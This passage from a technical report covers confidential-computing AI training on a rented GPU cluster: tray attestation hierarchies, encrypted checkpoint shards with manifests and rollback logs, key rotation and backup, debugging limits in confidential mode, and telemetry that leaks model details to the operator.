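Each compute tray has 12 reports to check, one from each of its four GPUs, two CPUs and four NICs, and two from its DPU. If every tray checked every other tray itself, the cluster's 2,052 trays would make 2,052 × 2,051 × 12 checks, or about 50 million. Doubling the cluster would quadruple that number.

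A hierarchy of signed statements avoids this. The verifier checks all 30,780 reports once and signs a statement for each of the 3,078 compute and switch trays. After the wiring tests, it signs a statement for each of the 114 racks, listing its trays, and one for the job, listing the racks. This takes 30,780 + 3,078 + 114 + 1 = 33,973 operations, and the total grows in proportion to the size of the cluster. When two trays connect, each checks only a few signatures on the other's credential.

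One central verifier could do all this, or each rack could have its own, running in an attested virtual machine. Local verifiers reduce traffic, but each becomes part of the TCB because it could admit an impostor. The Decoder's *With Groq 3 LPX, Nvidia adds dedicated inference hardware to its platform* (2026) describes a planned Rubin Ultra system that joins eight racks into one NVLink network of 576 GPUs, which would need another level of verification to test the wiring across all eight.

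A tray's credential should name the job, the rack, the tray's position in the rack, the software the tray runs and an expiry time. The software entry has to cover command-line arguments as well as the image, because one changed argument could make a training program save its checkpoints unencrypted. In Confidential AI's system, a program that starts from the right image but with different arguments does not get the key.

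The key service encrypts each secret to the public key in the credential so that no other machine can use the secret. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* describes a similar rule for a network of rented servers, where each released key works only in the virtual machine that passed verification. That system also spreads the checking across several validators so that no single one can manipulate the results. A developer could require two verifiers, run by different parties, to agree before the key service releases the model.

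### When one device has old firmware

With 30,780 reports, some will fail for innocent reasons. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of showing the wrong firmware, the chance that all pass is practically zero. A rule that every report must pass would therefore keep the job from starting.

The hierarchy limits the effect of each failure. At the same failure rate, about 25 of the 2,052 compute trays and 6 of the 1,026 switch trays would fail, spread over perhaps a quarter of the racks. The operator can update or replace those trays while the verifier admits the rest. A rack without one compute tray still has 68 working GPUs, but a job that divides the model into 72 equal parts cannot use that rack, so the cluster needs spare trays.

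The developer can also apply stricter checks to some devices than others. A GPU with the wrong firmware should be excluded, but a NIC that carries only ciphertext could join with a warning, because its firmware affects reliability more than secrecy. When firmware is updated during a run, the verifier can accept both the old and the new version until a deadline, so that the operator can't keep a vulnerable version indefinitely.

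A manufacturer normally raises the firmware's security version number when an update fixes a security flaw, so the verifier can set a minimum and reject any firmware below it, even if an old manifest still lists that firmware as valid.

### Replacing trays during the run

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records failures in detail for a large run on an older generation of GPUs. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s, or 7.8 a day, and attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. At the same rate per GPU, 8,208 GPUs would have 3.9 interruptions a day, about 3 of them from hardware.

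If each hardware problem takes out one compute tray, the cluster has to admit about 3 trays and check 36 reports a day. Over a 90-day run, that is roughly 270 trays and 3,200 reports, about a tenth of the original count. A tray that only restarts must also be admitted again, because it loses its session keys and its credential's private key when its virtual machine stops.

When a tray is replaced, the other 2,051 trays can keep their credentials. The verifier signs new statements for the replacement tray, its rack and the job, and the key service replaces any key that the old tray shared. If the developer instead checked the whole cluster after every interruption, the verifier would handle about 120,000 reports a day.

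The delay matters more than the number of checks. If admission takes ten minutes and every GPU waits, 3.9 interruptions a day waste 39 minutes a day, or 2.7% of the run. Spare trays that have already passed verification can reduce each delay to the time needed to issue a credential and load the checkpoint.

### Checking again

An attestation report describes a device's state at one moment. The operator could later reset a GPU into a different mode or replace a NIC, and a manufacturer could revoke a certificate. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup, which suits a short job better than a run of several months.

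The virtual machines in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware* repeat attestation about every 72 minutes. At that rate, the example cluster would produce 20 rounds a day, or 615,600 reports, about seven a second. One verifier could probably handle that if the trays attested at different times. The developer should measure whether the requests slow the GPUs, since one delayed GPU holds up all the others.

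Repeated checks catch replaced devices, changed settings and revoked certificates, and they limit how long a stolen credential remains useful. They are poor at catching an attacker who exploits a flaw in running software, because most measurements describe what loaded at startup and the attack could leave every measured value unchanged.

If a tray fails a repeat check, the developer has to decide how much recent training to discard. With checks every 72 minutes and ten-second steps, up to 432 steps could include gradients from a tampered tray. The safe choice is to return to the last checkpoint saved before the tray last passed a check.

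### NVIDIA's plans for racks and multiple nodes

NVIDIA engineers have publicly described the problem of binding devices together but have given little detail about their solution. In the abstract for a talk scheduled for the Confidential Computing Summit on 23 June 2026, Nertney and Gilson (2026) say they will cover NVIDIA's multi-node solution and the attestation of dozens of GPUs, CPUs and NVSwitch chips as one trusted system. That number fits a single Vera Rubin rack much better than a cluster of thousands of devices. The abstract does not explain which device collects the evidence, how the devices prove that they share a rack, or whether one rack can verify another.

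The engineers list several unsolved problems: inconsistent implementations, gaps in the standards for attestation policy, and the difficulty of binding separate components tightly enough to prevent relay and substitution attacks. They also plan to discuss out-of-band attestation, which normally means collecting evidence through management hardware instead of the tenant's software. This would help an operator check its own fleet, but a developer who distrusts the operator would still need the evidence to connect to something inside the TEE.

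NVIDIA nevertheless markets Rubin as the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. Its documents for switch trays, NICs and DPUs explain how to obtain and check separate reports, and a developer can use them to build a verifier today. The documents do not provide a signed statement that covers a whole rack. A buyer should ask NVIDIA for a sample statement and the rules for checking it.

### How admission fails

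| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Operator relays a report from another device | an identity is missing from the inventory or appears twice; NVLink tests run slowly | bind reports to an encrypted session; compare identities across the cluster |
| Reference values are too old | many devices fail together after a firmware update | load the new signed manifests and check the verifier's own version |
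| Reference values still allow vulnerable firmware | none, because the devices pass | set a minimum security version and an expiry date for each manifest |
| Verifier is unavailable | restarted trays cannot rejoin, then credentials expire | keep a second verifier and recent copies of the manifests |
| Operator replays an old report | the challenge in the report is missing or wrong | have the developer's verifier generate every challenge |
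| Thief has a manufacturer's signing key | probably none | compare certificates with the enrolled list |

The verifier's software can also be out of date. NVIDIA's August 2025 release required at least version 2.5.0 of its local GPU verifier.

The credentials' lifetime determines how much a verifier outage disrupts the job. If they last four hours, the whole job stops within four hours of the outage. If they last a day, the running trays continue, and about four interrupted trays would be waiting to rejoin after 24 hours. However, a stolen credential would also work for a day. The developer should stagger the expiry times so that thousands of trays do not need renewal at once.

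Local copies of the manifests and revocation data reduce dependence on NVIDIA's services. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that keeps both on the customer's premises and suits sites with no outside connection. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it. A verifier using stored revocation data will accept a newly revoked device until the next update, so the developer has to limit the age of the copy.

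A stolen NVIDIA signing key is more serious because it could endanger every device in the example cluster. In RATS terms, NVIDIA is both the endorser, which vouches for the devices' keys, and the provider of reference values. If a developer uses NVIDIA's remote service, NVIDIA is also the verifier. Running a separate verifier removes only that last role. On an Intel or AMD server, the CPU's report depends on a different company's key, so an attacker with only NVIDIA's key could not forge the combined evidence.

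Enrolment gives some protection even when one company signs everything. A thief with NVIDIA's key could create a convincing certificate for a fake GPU, but that certificate would not be on the list the developer made before the theft. Replacements are the weak point. A 90-day run needs about 270 replacement trays, and if the developer enrols them only as they arrive, each one gives the thief a chance to get a fake GPU onto the list. The developer should therefore enrol the spares with the rest of the cluster, before the run begins.

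## Encrypting training data and checkpoints

Once the key service accepts a tray, the tray reads and writes files on operator-run storage. The TEE protects only the data inside it, so the tray must encrypt everything it writes to that storage. The table assumes the example job trains on 10 trillion tokens, each already converted to a four-byte number.

| Item | Size in the example job | What a thief gains | What someone who alters it can do |
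|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenised training data | 40 TB | the dataset | slip in poisoned examples |
| Weights | 4 TB | the whole model | change the model's behaviour |
| Optimizer state | 8 TB | the ability to continue training | distort updates after a restart |
| Logs and crash dumps | varies | settings and progress; a dump of memory may hold weights or keys | hide a fault |

A checkpoint is the most valuable of these because it holds the whole model, while one GPU's memory holds about 1.4% of the weights. A thief who only wants to run the model can skip the optimizer state and round the weights to two bytes each. That leaves 2 TB, which takes 27 minutes to copy over a 10 Gb/s connection.

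### A key for every shard

The usual way to encrypt so much data is envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the data and a second key encrypts the first. A shard here is the part of the checkpoint that one GPU saves. Software in the tray's TEE would handle each shard as follows:

1. Generate a new random 256-bit data key.
2. Split the shard into chunks of 4 MB and encrypt each with AES-GCM, using the chunk's number as the nonce. Because the key is new, nonces can't repeat from an earlier checkpoint, even after a crash.
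3. Make each chunk's tag also cover the job's name, the training step, the shard number and the chunk number. If the operator swaps two chunks, the check fails.
4. Encrypt ("wrap") the data key with a job key, and store the wrapped data key beside the shard.

AES-GCM can encrypt at most about 69 GB under one nonce, so a larger shard has to be split into chunks. Chunks also let a reader verify 4 MB at a time.

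To restore the checkpoint, a tray gets the job key from the key service after attestation, unwraps the data keys and decrypts the shards. Confidential AI describes a similar arrangement for licensing a finished model to a customer, in which the encrypted weights and the key are brought together only inside the virtual machine that runs the model.

Each tray keeps the job key in memory, so it doesn't have to contact the key service for every shard. If the trays did, a checkpoint every five minutes would generate 2.4 million requests a day. According to Google Cloud's *Customer managed keys*, operations with keys in hardware modules or outside Google's cloud count against a customer's quota, so a job that used such keys for every shard could exhaust the quota.

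The drawback is that any of the 2,052 compute trays could decrypt the entire checkpoint. The developer can limit this by using 18 keys, one for each tray position in a rack, so a compromised tray can decrypt only one-eighteenth of the model. A stricter option is to wrap the data keys with a public key and keep the matching private key in the key service until a restart. Running trays could then write checkpoints but not read old ones.

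### Tying the shards to one step

A job that saves a checkpoint as 8,208 encrypted shards also needs a manifest, a signed list of the files that make up that checkpoint. If a crash interrupts the writing, storage may hold some shards from step 40,000 and others from step 39,970, and the job cannot detect the mix from encryption alone.

The manifest should record the job, the training step, a hash of every shard, how the model's matrices map onto the shards, and the job's position in the training data. It should also include the hash of the previous manifest and a counter that rises by one with each checkpoint. One tray acts as coordinator. It collects the hashes, and signs and uploads the manifest only after every shard is in storage. The job treats a checkpoint without a manifest as incomplete and ignores it.

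CoreWeave's object storage supports conditional writes, which can be set to fail if a file with the same name already exists. This stops two coordinators from overwriting each other's manifest by accident. It does not stop the operator from overwriting a manifest, because the operator runs the storage.

### Stopping a return to an old checkpoint

The operator can also keep an old checkpoint and present it as the newest. Its tags and signature are genuine, so it passes every check described so far. The operator could use this rollback attack to undo a correction to the model or make the developer pay to repeat weeks of training.

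To detect this, the job needs a record that the operator cannot rewind. Some security chips provide a counter that only goes up, but a counter in one machine is little help if the operator can replace that machine. The developer can run a small log elsewhere, perhaps as part of the key service. After uploading a manifest, the coordinator adds the manifest's counter and hash to the log. On restart, the job fetches the latest entry from the log and accepts only the matching manifest. The request should contain a fresh random challenge and the log should sign the reply, since the operator could otherwise replay an old reply.

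The job has to write the log entry last. If it crashes after uploading the manifest but before logging the upload, the job restarts from the previous checkpoint and loses a few minutes. If it wrote the log entry first, a crash could leave the log pointing to a checkpoint that does not exist.

The log also exposes a fork, in which the operator runs two copies of the job from one checkpoint. Both copies would try to add the same counter value, and the log would accept only one.

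Developers sometimes return to an earlier checkpoint on purpose, for example after finding a tampered tray. The log should allow this only with the developer's signature and should record it as a new entry.

### Writing 12 TB through a bounce buffer

Dividing 12 TB among 8,208 GPUs gives each about 1.46 GB to write. This works because all 114 racks hold identical copies of the model, so the 114 GPUs that hold the same 167 GB can each save a different 114th of it. If one rack wrote the whole checkpoint, each of its GPUs would have to save its full 167 GB.

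The published measurements cover encrypted transfers and checkpointing separately, so a developer has to combine them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that copies from a B200 to the CPU ran at 10.7 GB/s in confidential mode. It also reports 3.5 GB/s for copies to the GPU, against 51.6 GB/s without confidential mode, but doesn't explain why the two confidential-mode speeds differ. In the paper's tests by transfer size, speeds reach 3.5 GB/s only somewhere between 64 KB and 256 KB, so the slower figure may come from smaller transfers. Checkpoints use large transfers, so 10.7 GB/s is the better guide.

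| Stage | Speed per GPU | Time for 1.46 GB | Time for 167 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy to CPU, ordinary mode | 51.6 GB/s | 0.03 s | 3.2 s |
| Copy to CPU, confidential mode | 10.7 GB/s | 0.14 s | 16 s |
| The same at the slower figure | 3.5 GB/s | 0.42 s | 48 s |
| Encrypt for storage on one CPU core | 13.9 GB/s | 0.11 s | 12 s |
| Send through the DPU, shared by four GPUs | 12.5 GB/s | 0.12 s | 13 s |

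The first row uses the speed of copies to the GPU for both directions. All the GPU figures come from Intel servers. The example cluster's Grace CPUs use a faster link, and NVIDIA has not published the link's speed in confidential mode.

The storage system is likely to be slower than any of these stages. Assuming it accepts 1 TB/s in total, a 12 TB checkpoint takes 12 seconds to write with or without confidential mode.

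Extra threads do not speed up the encrypted copy, because each GPU's secure session runs on one CPU core. Asad and Grunseid found that as the thread count rose from 1 to 16, copies from the GPU stayed near 10 GB/s and copies to the GPU fell from 10.2 to 5.4 GB/s. This limit matters much more for gradients than for checkpoints. If a job had to send its 110 GB of gradients through the bounce buffer, the copy alone would take about ten seconds per step. The checkpoint would add only about 1% to that traffic.

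### How often to save

Suppose each checkpoint stops training for c seconds, the job saves every T seconds, and failures come every M seconds on average. The job loses c/T of its time to saving and about T/(2M) to repeated work, since failures happen on average halfway between two checkpoints. The total loss is smallest when T is √(2cM). At the example cluster's estimated 3.9 interruptions a day, M is about 22,150 seconds.

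The table compares a job that waits 12 seconds for storage with one that waits 0.14 seconds for the encrypted copy. It leaves out restart time.

| Time between checkpoints | Lost if the whole write blocks training | Lost if only the copy does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 20.1% | 0.4% |
| 5 minutes | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| 12 minutes | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| 1 hour | 8.5% | 8.1% |

The best checkpoint interval for the job that waits for storage is about twelve minutes. For the job that doesn't wait, it is about 80 seconds, and the job loses 0.36% of its time. Without confidential mode, that job would lose about 0.16% at its best interval, so the bounce buffer would take about 0.2% of a well-designed job's time.

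### Letting training continue

Getting close to these figures requires asynchronous checkpointing, in which the job copies its state to CPU memory and resumes while other software writes it to storage. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a pipeline in a real training run. Between steps, the job identifies what to save and starts copying it from the GPUs. A separate service then writes the files and can finish even if the training job crashes. The reported overhead on training is negligible.

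In a confidential virtual machine, the writing service handles plaintext, so it must be part of the attested software. The Beam service receives data through memory shared between programs. A confidential version must keep this data in the virtual machine's private memory, not in memory that the host can read.

Many background copies make the program wait in confidential mode, so the developer should move the copy to a worker thread. Asad and Grunseid built and tested this change in inference software. A training job must also keep the weights from changing during the copy, for example by first duplicating the 1.46 GB inside the GPU if there is enough memory.

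Asynchronous saving can be slower than ordinary saving in poorly designed software. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) attributes this to systems that process one shard at a time, allocating CPU memory, copying the shard and writing it out before starting the next. Its own system reserves memory for all the shards in advance. Reserving memory early should help in confidential mode too, although the virtual machine can't pin that memory for fast GPU access.

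*GoCkpt* (2025) spreads the copying of a checkpoint over several steps and uses the gradients to update the parts copied earlier. With a checkpoint every 50 or 200 steps, it raised training throughput by 6.8 to 38.4% over traditional asynchronous methods. Its faster version cut the stall on a one-billion-parameter model to between 0.5 and 10% of the stall with traditional methods. The tests used small models, and in confidential mode the additional gradients would have to go through the bounce buffer. The method offers little benefit to a job that stalls for only 0.14 seconds.

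Some checkpoints do not need to reach storage. *BitSnap* (2025) saves first to memory, and an agent then writes the data to disk in the background. In its example, four GPUs save every 20 iterations and one GPU fails to save at iteration 100. The job restarts from the copy of iteration 80 that is still in memory. If the copies in memory are damaged, the job loads from disk, which takes longer.

Checkpoint copies in memory stay inside the TEE and need no storage keys, but they disappear when the virtual machine stops. A replacement tray would have to fetch its state from the matching tray in another rack. Every rack holds the whole model, so the cluster already has 114 copies. The trays still need to keep a copy from the last step that all racks completed, because a crash can leave some racks one update ahead of others.

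### Restarting on a different number of GPUs

Loading takes longer than saving because every GPU needs all 167 GB of its state. At 10.2 GB/s, the encrypted copy to the GPU takes about 16 seconds. If all 114 racks read their own copy, storage would have to deliver 1.37 PB, which would take 23 minutes at 1 TB/s. Reading each shard once and passing it between racks over the encrypted network is better. CoreWeave claims its storage cache delivers up to 7 GB/s per GPU, and at that rate each GPU's state would take 24 seconds to read.

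The cluster may also restart with 113 racks instead of 114. If the manifest maps the model's matrices to shards and chunks, each GPU can still find and decrypt the chunks it needs. A manifest that recorded only which GPU wrote each shard wouldn't show where to send the shards written by the 114th rack.

For the same reason, the developer should not tie storage keys to individual chips. Doing so would stop the operator from opening the checkpoint elsewhere, but part of the checkpoint would become unreadable if a chip failed. The 18 position keys still work if a rack is lost. If the developer divides the model differently, the key service has to give each tray the additional keys it needs.

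### Direct transfer from GPU to storage

GPUDirect Storage moves data directly between GPU memory and storage. NVIDIA's *Magnum IO GPUDirect Storage* says this avoids extra copies through a bounce buffer in CPU memory. NVIDIA lists several storage systems that support it, including VAST's.

Network storage normally needs GPUDirect RDMA to reach GPU memory, so GPUDirect Storage probably does not work in confidential mode either. Asad and Grunseid expect direct paths to return once a platform supports TDISP for both the GPU and the NIC. TDISP is the protocol for admitting devices to a TEE.

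Even then, the direct path would add the NIC to the TCB unless the GPU encrypted the shard first. Since the copy through the CPU takes only 0.14 seconds, a developer who distrusts the operator should keep encrypting in the virtual machine.

### Who does the encrypting

Cloud providers offer several ways for customers to hold their own storage keys. These differ in which machine encrypts the data.

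| Service | Where the bulk encryption happens | What the customer holds |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave SSE-C | CoreWeave's storage | the key, sent with each request |
| Google Cloud customer-supplied keys | Google's storage | the key, sent with each request |
| Crusoe with Amazon keys | Crusoe's systems | the key that wraps the data key |
| AWS external key store | AWS or the customer, depending on use | a key outside AWS |
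| CoreWeave Remote Key Encryption | not specified | keys in the customer's own system |
| Encryption inside the TEE | the tray | all keys |

CoreWeave customers who use SSE-C send their key with every upload, and CoreWeave encrypts the data and keeps only a hash of the key. *About SSE-C* advertises this as "complete control over your encryption keys". On Google Cloud, the raw key stays in the storage system's memory until the request finishes, according to *Customer-supplied encryption keys*. Crusoe, a cloud company, encrypts the data itself and uses the customer's key only to wrap its data key. All three protect against stolen disks, but an operator who controls the storage software could read the data while encrypting it.

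AWS lets customers keep encryption keys in an external system that AWS reaches through a proxy. Customers can use these keys to encrypt data before uploading it, although AWS emphasizes their use for encryption by its own services. With server-side encryption, customers can refuse future requests to use the keys but cannot take back plaintext that AWS has already seen.

In October 2026 CoreWeave announced Remote Key Encryption, which it says lets customers keep control of the keys that protect stored data, whether those keys are in a software manager, a hardware module or another cloud. The announcement covers data at rest and does not identify the machine that encrypts it. Buyers should ask CoreWeave which machine does this, and until they have an answer they should encrypt checkpoints inside the TEE. The provider's encryption can then serve as a second layer.

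VAST Data, a storage company, connects keys to attestation more closely. According to VAST, as reported in *Vast Data launches confidential computing service for sensitive workloads* (Gillin, 2026), its DataEnclave service checks the hardware, software and policies before decrypting a model or data. VAST also claims that the model's developer and the customer each keep their own keys, and that the service logs every key release. The log is stored in VAST's own database, so it could not replace an outside log as protection against a hostile operator.

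DataEnclave is mainly for running finished models on a customer's private data. VAST Data's conference session description, *Confidential AI*, presents it as a way to run closed models on customers' own premises. A training cluster would also need shards, manifests and rollback protection.

In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the platform operator runs the storage but should not have access to model keys or unencrypted weights. The supplier of the confidential computing software should not hold production keys either, unless it openly runs the key service.

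### Random access to training data

Training programs read examples in shuffled order, so a data loader has to fetch and decrypt small pieces of large files. The chunks used for checkpoints would work but waste bandwidth. An example of 8,000 tokens takes 32 KB, and reading it from a random place in a file with 4 MB chunks requires fetching and decrypting about 126 times that much data. With 64 KB chunks, the factor is about three, and the tags still add only 0.02% to the file size.

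Text needs so little bandwidth that either chunk size is acceptable. If a 90-day run reads 10 trillion tokens once, the whole cluster loads about 5 MB/s. Even with 4 MB chunks, it would load about 650 MB/s, which one CPU core could decrypt. Video and images are larger and often compressed. NVIDIA's August 2025 release did not support its function for decompressing batches of data on the GPU in confidential mode, so the CPU may have to decompress them.

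Integrity matters at least as much as secrecy for training data, because without it the operator could insert poisoned examples. Ordinary disk encryption often hides data without detecting changes, so the loader should use authenticated chunks and a signed list of files, like the checkpoint's manifest. The operator can still see which chunks the job reads and when, and can infer the model's size from the size of the checkpoints or from the gradient traffic.

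### Rotating and losing keys

Envelope encryption makes a job key easy to replace. The key service unwraps the 8,208 data keys and wraps them again under a new job key, which changes about half a megabyte and leaves the 12 TB of encrypted data unchanged. This is enough for routine rotation, but it doesn't protect the old files if a thief already has a copy of them and the old job key.

Deleting checkpoints has the same weakness, because the operator could keep copies of the shards and their wrapped keys. A job that saves every five minutes produces about 3.5 PB a day, so it has to delete most of its checkpoints. The developer can make old checkpoints unreadable by using a new wrapping key each day and destroying it when that day's checkpoints are no longer needed.

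Losing a key by accident is worse. CoreWeave warns that neither it nor the customer can recover data without the key, and makes the customer responsible for generating, storing, distributing, rotating and backing up keys. If the example cluster lost its only job key and then crashed on day 80, the developer would lose about 16 million GPU-hours of work. If someone notices the loss while the job is still running, the GPUs still hold the state and can save it under a new key.

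The developer should keep a backup of the key outside the operator's control, and can split it among five people so that any three can rebuild it. The operator can also delete the files, so the developer needs a copy of the encrypted checkpoint elsewhere. Sending 12 TB over a 10 Gb/s connection takes about 2.7 hours, which makes a daily copy practical.

An intact key can also become unavailable if someone updates the training software without registering its new measurement. The running trays continue normally, but the key service refuses to release the key to them after the next restart. Regular test restores on spare trays catch this problem and let the developer check that the job rejects an altered chunk, a missing shard or an outdated manifest.

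## Operating and debugging a job whose data the operator cannot read

At the failure rate Meta recorded for Llama 3, the example cluster would have about four interruptions a day. The operator's technicians replace failed parts and watch for overheating and bad links, while the developer's engineers work out why a model has stopped learning. Both groups can inspect almost anything on an ordinary cluster, but confidential mode removes much of what the technicians use and some of what the engineers use.

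*Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing* (Nertney, 2026) divides the work among a hardware administrator, a host administrator, a virtual machine administrator and the users of virtual machines and containers. On a rented cluster, the operator normally fills the first two roles and the developer fills the rest.

| Evidence | Ordinary cluster | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Console | both groups can read it | operator sees the host's messages and anything the virtual machine prints to its virtual serial port |
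| Crash dump | operator can copy a virtual machine's whole memory | operator gets ciphertext; the developer has to make and encrypt dumps inside the TEE |
| Profiler trace | developer records it with NVIDIA's Nsight tools | unavailable in full confidential mode |
| GPU counters | both groups can read them | performance counters are off; the management controller still gets general health data |
| Packet capture | operator can read gradients | sizes, times and addresses, if the TEE encrypts the data first |
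| Loss curve | on the developer's dashboard, and readable by host administrators | software in the TEE has to encrypt it for the developer |
| Weights, gradients and other tensors | readable by any host administrator | readable only by software in the TEE |

The console is an easily overlooked way for data to leak. The host provides the virtual serial port, so the operator can read any file path or layer name that an error message prints there.

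Technicians also lose their usual monitoring software. NVIDIA (2025) advises against installing the GPU driver on the host, because a host that has claimed a GPU cannot pass it to a virtual machine. Ordinary GPU monitoring tools do not work without the driver. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata*, ordinary servers get DCGM, NVIDIA's GPU monitoring software, while confidential ones get programs that set the confidential mode and hand GPUs to virtual machines. Detailed GPU monitoring has to run inside the TEE, where the developer decides what it reports.

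### Tools that stop working

NVIDIA's firewalls block Nsight Systems, the profiler that shows what each GPU is doing over time. The function for timing GPU events may still run and return a plausible but wrong number instead of an error. NVIDIA's operations guide describes the function's results as inaccurate and advises against using it.

A confidential GPU's timeline can also look faulty when nothing is wrong. CUDA can normally start one GPU program before the previous one has finished. In confidential mode the programs still run correctly, but they don't overlap as expected.

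Under Protected PCIe, NVIDIA does not support its Multi-Process Service, which lets several programs use a GPU at once. Protected PCIe also stops programs from sharing GPU memory, so a separate diagnostic program can't read the training program's tensors on the GPU. The developer has to build any checks that read those tensors into the training program before the run starts.

These restrictions come from documents on single-GPU mode and Protected PCIe. A developer who plans to use Confidential Bare Metal on GB300 racks should ask NVIDIA for the equivalent list.

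### Debug modes and approved tools

NVIDIA's developer-tools mode restores profiling by turning the performance counters back on, but NVIDIA notes that it also disables security protections. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP have debug settings, chosen when the virtual machine starts, that let the host read the machine's private memory.

Attestation has to expose these modes because the software looks the same in all of them. A virtual machine with debugging enabled can load the same image as a production one, so its software hash matches. The verifier must therefore also check the debug flag, a separate field in the CPU's report. NVIDIA's GPU attestation fails when it detects that the GPU is in developer-tools mode.

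The operator controls the GPU's confidential-computing mode, but a change takes effect only after a reset, which clears the GPU and ends its session. An operator can sabotage a job this way but cannot gain access to the performance counters while the GPU still holds the model.

A developer can keep a few trays in developer-tools mode for profiling and configure the key service to withhold production keys from them. Those trays can run a model of the same shape with random weights and made-up data. This protects the trained weights, but the operator may still learn the architecture, so the most sensitive profiling is best done on the developer's own machines.

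Some faults appear only in the real job. To diagnose them, the developer needs programs that it has reviewed, signed and built into the attested image, each with a fixed output. One might count invalid numbers in each layer, and another might list the operations a GPU is waiting for. But an engineer with an unexpected question has to wait for someone to approve a new tool. A login with full access would be quicker, but anyone who stole the engineer's password could then copy the weights. A reasonable compromise is to let the image run extra tools that two people have signed.

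### A GPU that computes wrong values

Meta attributed six of the 419 interruptions in its Llama 3 run to silent data corruption, in which hardware returns a wrong result without reporting an error. At the same rate per GPU, the example cluster would have about five such interruptions in 90 days.

Suppose one GPU starts to multiply incorrectly when it is hot. Its gradients enter the all-reduce, so all 114 copies of the model get the same wrong totals, and comparing their weights doesn't reveal the fault. To find it, the job can pause and give every rack the same batch and random seeds. If the software does its arithmetic in a fixed order, matching GPUs in all the racks should produce identical gradients. Tensor parallelism spreads a bad GPU's errors throughout its rack, so this test identifies only the rack. Each of the rack's 72 GPUs then runs the same small self-test, and the faulty GPU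 is the one whose answer differs. If the first test takes ten seconds, running it every hour uses 0.3% of the training time.

The racks should compare gradients, or hashes of them, inside their TEEs. When a GPU fails, the operator can safely receive its serial number, position, temperature and error counts, the time of the failure, and the result of a self-test that uses made-up inputs.

Confirming the fault takes longer than on an ordinary cluster, where a technician can log in while the GPU is hot and failing. On a confidential cluster, the tray first has to leave the job and restart, and the GPU may then pass the self-test because it has cooled down. The operator could reasonably hesitate to replace a GPU that passes, and the developer won't share the gradients that prove the fault. Their contract should settle this in advance, for example by letting the developer reject a small number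 of GPUs without proof.

### A stalled all-reduce

Suppose training stops. Each GPU keeps a count of the all-reduces it has started. In one group of 114 matching GPUs, 113 have started operation 1,412 and the last has not, so the operator checks that GPU's tray first. The other 71 groups finish the operation but soon stall too, because their racks need results from the stalled GPUs.

The operator can be given the location of the suspected faulty component, the time it stopped and a general category such as "network", "GPU" or "key". It can already read link errors and packet counts from its own switches. The program's stack trace and the names and sizes of the tensors should stay inside the TEE because they describe the model's design. Crash dumps should stay there too, since a dump of a hung program may contain its encryption keys.

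Diagnosis is slower partly because encryption adds new causes of failure. An expired credential, a failed key exchange or a copy engine that has run out of nonces can look like a bad cable from outside the TEE. The software in the TEE should log each of these separately, or technicians may spend an hour replacing working cables.

Ordinary fixes can also make things worse. The driver normally shuts down a GPU's state when no program is using it. In confidential mode, according to NVIDIA, this destroys the session keys, and the GPU will not open another session without a reset that scrubs it. Keeping persistence mode on prevents this, because a background service then holds the driver open. Google Cloud warns against restarting that service on its confidential machines once persistence mode is on, because doing so can break the secure connection and require a reboot. Clearing the GPU's ready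 flag after attestation stops the driver from loading until someone resets the whole virtual machine.

Any of these mistakes sends the tray back through admission. Every ten minutes that the whole cluster waits wastes 1,368 GPU-hours.

### A loss spike

If the loss triples at step 40,000, the operator may notice nothing, because the GPUs still appear to be running normally. The developer's engineers suspect a bad batch of data, an error in the training code or a hardware fault. They can load the last checkpoint before the spike and repeat the steps on different trays with the same data and random seeds. A second spike would point to the data or the code. If the loss stays normal, they can examine the original trays as they would for silent corruption.

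One spare rack can recompute a step's gradient without stopping the job. It computes the 114 racks' shares of the batch one after another and adds up the gradients, which takes about 19 minutes per step at ten seconds a share. The sum may differ slightly from the original because of rounding, but not by enough to hide a large spike. The spare rack adds about 0.9% to the size of the cluster.

The operator needs evidence from this incident only if the replay points to a faulty tray. The job encrypts the loss curve and the size of each layer's gradients inside the TEE, then sends them to the developer's own systems. Engineers should examine tensors and training examples on the spare rack, because copying a suspicious batch to a laptop takes it outside the TEE's protection.

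On an ordinary cluster, an engineer can print any tensor from the running job within minutes. If the approved tools on a confidential cluster can't answer a question, getting the answer may take a day, most of it spent on review. Engineers can avoid some of this delay by recording more data during training, such as the identifiers of every batch and the largest gradient in each layer.

### Telemetry and what it leaks

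An operator needs some telemetry to keep the building safe and bill correctly. The safest way to provide it is for a program in the TEE to send only the fields that the operator and customer have agreed on, at a fixed interval and precision.

| Field | Why the operator wants it | What it reveals | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per rack | safety, cooling, billing | length of training steps, pauses, restarts | operator has its own meters, so assume it knows |
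| Temperature | safety | the same, less precisely | one average per tray per minute |
| Memory and link errors | finding parts to replace | very little | send counts |
| GPU memory in use | planning capacity | size of the model | withhold |
| GPU utilisation | checking for idle machines | training method | daily average |
| GPU-hours | billing | rough total of computation | unavoidable |

An operator can estimate the model's size from memory use. Each GPU in the example job holds 167 GB of saved state and 56 GB of gradients. With another 17 GB of temporary data, it would report 240 GB in use. Multiplying this by the 72 GPUs and dividing by 16 bytes per parameter would give 1.08 trillion parameters, 8% above the true figure.

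The timing of power use and network traffic can reveal how a model is being trained. A steady ten-second rhythm in power use, with matching bursts of network traffic, suggests that the model is learning from a fixed dataset. Long stretches of computation with little traffic between racks, followed by bursts of gradients, would fit reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and then learns from their scores. Dummy work could smooth the power use, but the developer would have to pay for the electricity.

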